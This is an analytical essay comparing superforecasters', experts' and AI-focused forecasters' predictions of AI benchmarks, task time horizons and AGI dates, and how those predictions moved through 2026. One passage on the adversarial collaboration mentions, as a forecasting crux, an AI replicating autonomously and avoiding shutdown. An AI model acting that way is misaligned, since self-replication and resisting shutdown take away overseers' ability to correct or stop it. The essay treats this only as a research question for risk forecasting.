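Most forecasters, including Todd, were right to expect little effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd attributes his earlier errors mainly to not knowing whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress continued at the faster rate. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose at a constant rate, and even someone who follows AI every day can make both mistakes. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 10% to 20% takes about as much progress as going from 2% to 4%, so scores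 climb quickly after a slow start.

### No direct contest between the groups

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of Samotsvety and generalist superforecasters on the same AI questions. The XPT compared superforecasters with specialists, and the AI Digest survey had no separate group of generalists. LEAP includes both superforecasters and AI experts, but its experts are not a forecasting team with a record like Samotsvety's. Steinhardt's questions come closest, because superforecasters and the Metaculus community forecast the same benchmarks. Metaculus did better on them.

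Sarma and colleagues recommend regular tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. It would take a fair number of questions to tell which group is more accurate. Suppose one group gives each event a 24.6% chance and the other gives it 9.7%, as the XPT's groups did on average, and the first group is exactly right. Each question then multiplies the odds in the first group's favor by only about 1.1 on average, because most of the events don't happen and each one that doesn't slightly favors the more skeptical group. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 32 independent questions, and AI questions are rarely independent. The eight Samotsvety members who are also superforecasters would complicate the comparison further.

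### From benchmarks to AGI dates

The group that forecasts benchmarks more accurately might not have the better AGI timeline. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. Someone can also predict rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect AGI to be decades away, as Epoch AI explains. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, disagree more about how much benchmark scores reveal about AGI than about how fast those scores will rise.

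RE-Bench's tasks resemble AI research, but each one has a clear goal and gives quick feedback, while real research involves large bodies of code and several projects at once. In a study that METR (2025) published before AI passed the human level on RE-Bench, both experts and superforecasters said they would learn little from that milestone about whether AI progress would accelerate. Many already expected AI to reach it by 2027. Both groups said they would learn more from AI beating human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. In that case, the median expert would give a threefold acceleration a 20.5% chance, and the median superforecaster 18%.

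The effect of a benchmark result on an AGI forecast depends on how much more likely the result is if AGI is near than if it isn't. Someone who gives AGI a 6% chance within 20 years, as the XPT's closing survey implies, might think rapid benchmark progress has a 60% chance if AGI is that close and a 40% chance if it isn't. Seeing that progress should then raise her forecast only to about 9%. If she instead thinks the chances are 90% and 20%, her forecast should rise to about 22%. These benchmark probabilities are invented, but two people who choose different ones can see the same results and still disagree widely without either making a mistake.

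Forecasts of spending bear more directly on AGI dates, at least for people who think computing power drives progress. Epoch's "Direct Approach" model uses scaling laws to estimate how much computation transformative AI would need, then projects when someone could afford it. With Epoch's own inputs, the median date is 2036. Hadshar got 2065 after substituting the XPT superforecasters' forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress, and 2052 with the experts' forecasts. Spending growth made the most difference, and it is one of the subjects on which superforecasters seem to have been furthest off.

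Correcting that error might not have changed their minds about AGI. With their own inputs, the model produced a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their direct answer was under 4%. They evidently did not believe that enough computing power would produce transformative AI on that schedule, and no benchmark or spending figure has shown whether they were right.

In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm AGI's existence by 2030, and AI specialists gave 9%. When the question resolves that year, a yes will favor the specialists by 9 to 1, but a no will favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.

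## Whether generalists shortened their timelines as they learned more

The Bostrom question will not resolve until 2030, but superforecasters have had several chances to reconsider their AGI dates. They have debated people who expect AGI soon, and since 2022 they have watched AI improve faster than they predicted. If they gave late dates because they knew little about AI, both experiences should have led them to give earlier ones.

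Superforecasters' responses to new AI systems are a better test of whether learning more shortens timelines than their responses to discussion. A superforecaster who changes her forecast after weeks of discussion may have learned something, or she may have heard one-sided arguments, as the selection explanation suggests. She can see what AI systems do without relying on those arguments.

### Discussion during the XPT

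During the XPT, superforecasters' answers about advanced AI drew closer together, while the few AI specialists' answers spread apart. Hadshar measures this by the standard deviation, which does not show whether the medians moved earlier or later.

A single person can cause a large fall in the standard deviation. Suppose 32 superforecasters give dates that average 2060, with a standard deviation of 20 years, and one more says 2300. The standard deviation for all 33 is about 46 years. If that person switches to 2150, the standard deviation falls 45%, to 25 years, and the median doesn't change. The superforecasters' actual standard deviation on this question fell 38%. Extreme answers matter less on the Bostrom question, where answers must be between 0% and 100%, so several people probably changed their minds there.

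However the medians moved, superforecasters still ended up expecting advanced AI 14 years later than the specialists did. They knew the main arguments for earlier dates. According to Hadshar, teams noted that AI had progressed faster than people predicted, that other forecasts had recently moved earlier, and that people who had spent a long time thinking about timelines tended to expect AGI sooner. The last point is close to the familiarity explanation. Some participants replied that the case for early dates relied too much on the recent past.

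### The adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute's smaller study, published in 2024, gave 22 people eight weeks to work only on AI risk, but the skeptics and the concerned group remained far apart. The skeptics' median odds of an AI-caused existential catastrophe rose by a fifth and the concerned group's fell by a quarter, so neither group moved much more than the other. The concerned group's odds were still about 200 times the skeptics'. These forecasts are about risk, so they are only indirect evidence about AGI dates.

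Many participants did not attribute these changes to arguments they heard in the project. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

To find the source of the disagreement, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked participants to propose "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could replicate on its own and avoid being shut down. The Institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants' risk forecasts by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

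Progress in many AI abilities and AI's near-term economic effects were even weaker cruxes. The skeptics had thus indicated in 2023 that rapid benchmark progress would not change their view of the risk much. If their view barely changed when that progress came, that would not mean they had missed it.

The groups' timelines differed mainly in how long they expected AI to take to go from surpassing people at most cognitive work to being far more capable than people in every relevant domain. The Institute listed this difference among the main causes of the disagreement about risk. Some skeptics expected a "long tail" of tasks that would still require humans. Others thought an AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe damage.

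The selection explanation better fits the finding that, for both groups, a highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The Institute thought participants would most likely treat such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence, rather than follow their peers for social reasons. But if each group mainly watches its own members, the same news can reach both groups without making their views converge.

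### Forecasts of faster AI research

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters about a threefold acceleration in AI progress. The experts had experience in technical AI research or AI forecasting, and METR warns that they were not typical of AI specialists.

METR measured progress by "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. The acceleration would count as threefold only if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

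| Event | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme societal events | above 18% | below 0.5% |

Assuming the hypothetical result in the second row multiplied the superforecasters' odds of acceleration by about 2.5 and barely changed the experts'. If superforecasters would update as they said, one demonstration of AI's research ability would nearly close the gap on this question. This supports the familiarity explanation, because the disagreement was largely about what AI would soon be able to do.

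The disagreement about extreme effects on society, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year or disasters on the scale of COVID-19, was much harder to resolve. When METR told forecasters to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their probabilities by similar proportions, so the superforecasters' probabilities remained very low. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. Superforecasters were split on whether it did, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the most extreme effects. There were few participants, and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude, so a few different answers could change the medians substantially.

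A threefold acceleration looked less unlikely by November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. If progress starts 2027 at twice the historical rate and accelerates exponentially, it must reach about 4.3 times the historical rate by the end of 2028 to average three times that rate over the two years.

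But this calculation mixes two baselines. If Anthropic's progress in 2024 and 2025 was already faster than between 2018 and 2024, the threshold is closer than calculated. Outsiders also cannot check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### LEAP's eighth wave

LEAP's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, is the best evidence on how superforecasters responded to AI progress, because the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from mid-2025. Panelists used the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society, to estimate AI's impact by 2040. Level 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is that of a century, such as electricity; level 9 is that of a millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is that of an epoch, where Silver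 places the rise of humans.

The first two rows below cover only people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected impact by 2040, mid-2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Average expected impact by 2040, spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Median year for 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
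| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Median year for AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | – |

The impact superforecasters expected from AI rose by 0.39 levels in nine months, about twice the experts' rise of 0.20. In mid-2025, the largest group of superforecasters (38%) thought AI would most likely be the technology of a decade. By spring 2026, the largest group (43%) thought it would most likely be the technology of a century. The gap between the superforecasters' and experts' averages halved, from 0.36 levels to 0.17.

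The familiarity explanation predicts this, though participants did not all move the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 15% of participants had raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% had lowered it by more than one level, and the rest had stayed within one level of their original forecast. A superforecaster can also come to expect AI to have a much larger impact by 2040 without changing her date for AGI.

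Even after the shift, about 70% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. They would probably have been more pessimistic if they had simply adopted the views of the community that worries most about AI.

Superforecasters were also more aggressive than experts about software tasks. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. Reaching 3.5 hours by the end of the year would require it to double about every seven months, close to the average rate from 2019 to 2025. Getting from there to eight hours by mid-2028 would require a doubling only every 15 months. For experts, who gave 2030, the corresponding figure is nearly three years. Both groups thus seem to have expected progress to slow, experts much more sharply. (These rates combine medians from two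 questions, so few individual panelists may have held them.)

On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published an 80% time horizon of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of 2026 and within half an hour of the other two medians.

### How far superforecasters' AGI dates have moved

LEAP has no earlier answers to compare with its eighth wave's AGI forecasts, so they can't directly show whether superforecasters changed their timelines. Other surveys give a rough idea. In the winter of 2022–23, the XPT superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. In May 2023, the superforecasters in Good Judgment's review of Carlsmith's report gave it a 40% chance by 2070. In spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters gave it about a 40% chance by 2047.

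The three surveys had different respondents and definitions, and LEAP's milestone is easier than the XPT survey's because it leaves out physical work. Even so, the gap between 40% by 2047 and 13% by 2070 is so large that superforecasters as a group almost certainly expect AGI sooner than they did in 2022.

Without assuming that AGI arrives this century, the generalists' implied median was around 2077 on the Bostrom question in 2022 and around 2054 in LEAP in 2026. Over roughly the same period, the median for general AI in the more AI-focused Metaculus community moved from 2040 to November 2030.

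| Years until AGI, by median forecast | Late 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | about 55 | about 28 |
| Metaculus community | about 18 | about 4 |

The gap between the two groups' dates shrank from about 37 years in 2022 to 24 in 2026, so generalists moved closer to the AI-focused forecasters. But superforecasters roughly halved their expected wait for AGI, while Metaculus users cut theirs by about three-quarters. The superforecasters' wait was three times as long as the Metaculus users' in 2022 and more than six times as long in 2026. These figures depend on which question is used, since the superforecasters' 2022 date for the four-test "advanced AI" was already 2060.

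The gap between superforecasters and experts has nearly disappeared on computing hardware, a subject the XPT's superforecasters had gotten badly wrong. In LEAP's December 2025 survey, the median superforecaster expected the world's largest data centers to have 86 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. Experts expected 92, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that the difference was not statistically significant.

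The ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, was about harms, and the published highlights include no new AGI date. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. Here too, superforecasters no longer made the more conservative forecasts.

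### From software tasks to whole occupations

METR's newest results suggest that even the superforecasters' date for eight-hour tasks was too late. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now had a 50% chance of completing tasks of up to 27 hours. METR has found very similar trends at 50% and 80% success. If the 80% horizon doubled at that rate from the Mythos result in the spring, it would have reached eight hours about five months later, in the autumn of 2026.

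The horizons are uncertain, but this has little effect on the predicted dates of milestones. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that error changes the date of a milestone by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

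*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, but rises steadily beyond that. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early growth in time horizons was less impressive than it looked, but this objection does not apply to the recent growth from a few hours to a day.

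Superforecasters' median date for AGI was 19 years after their median date for eight-hour tasks, and the gap for experts was 20 years. The two groups disagreed slightly about how fast AI would master measured tasks, and hardly at all about how much longer it would take to generally replace professional work. Most of their disagreement with Samotsvety or the AI Futures Project must therefore be about how long that replacement would take.

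There are good reasons to expect some delay. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job. METR times people who are new to a project, and an experienced employee can do far more in eight hours. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score.

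AI systems are still weaker where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models' evaluation designs were "borderline above the bar", while those from a year earlier were clearly below it.

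LEAP's definition makes the second step longer, because it requires AI to outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Suppose there are 20 kinds of occupation and AI has a 95% chance of meeting the standard in each by 2035. If the outcomes are independent, AI has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of meeting it in all 20. The actual chance would be higher, because progress in one occupation would usually go with progress in others. But someone can still, without contradiction, expect AI to do nearly everything by 2035 and give a median for AGI later than 2035.

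This may not justify two decades. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data on real work inside OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's trend. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so if horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would be about a year and a half behind the extrapolated ones.

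Progress on real work would have to be much slower for the delay to last until the 2040s. Suppose, for illustration, that AI can now reliably do 15 minutes of professional work, and AGI requires a full working year of 2,000 hours. That takes 13 doublings, or about four years at METR's rate. For AGI to arrive only in 2047, each doubling would have to take about 19 months, five times as long. Naam does report that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that difference lasts, a date in the 2040s is quite reasonable, but four months of data from one company aren't enough to show that it will.

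### Whether superforecasters are simply late

A less charitable reading is that superforecasters respond to evidence in the right direction but too slowly, and that their AGI dates will keep moving earlier until they match those of people who follow AI closely. Their expected-impact forecasts fit this reading well, since their average in spring 2026 was 7.89, almost exactly the same as the experts' average nine months earlier.

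A forecaster who updates too slowly should also tend to revise in the same direction repeatedly. If she uses evidence well, nobody should be able to predict which way her next revision will go. If she thinks she will probably expect AGI sooner a year from now, she already has a reason to expect it sooner today. Superforecasters' forecasts shifted toward earlier AGI from the XPT to Good Judgment's exercise and again from there to LEAP, which is consistent with slow updating. But this is weak evidence, since two unpredictable revisions would go in the same direction half the time.

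People who follow AI closely have had the same trouble. Lifland moved his AGI median earlier several times in a row, then in 2025 moved it to a later date. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes her January prediction that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. METR soon estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five when she made the forecast, and by early March she considered her prediction much too conservative. In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her original figure, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. Cotra works at METR, so lack of familiarity cannot explain why she found the trend hard to judge.

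By spring 2026, superforecasters were ahead of experts in their forecasts for software tasks, which is evidence against the idea that they updated slowly because they knew too little about AI. Both groups' forecasts lagged behind events, and the experts' median date for AGI was later than the superforecasters'.

LEAP could distinguish between the two readings by asking its AGI question again before the panel ends in 2028. If AI reaches the eight-hour milestone in 2026 or 2027 and superforecasters still expect general replacement of professional work to take another 19 years, their AGI median should move only a year or two earlier, to about 2045 or 2046. If they have been updating too slowly about AGI itself, the 19-year interval should also shrink.
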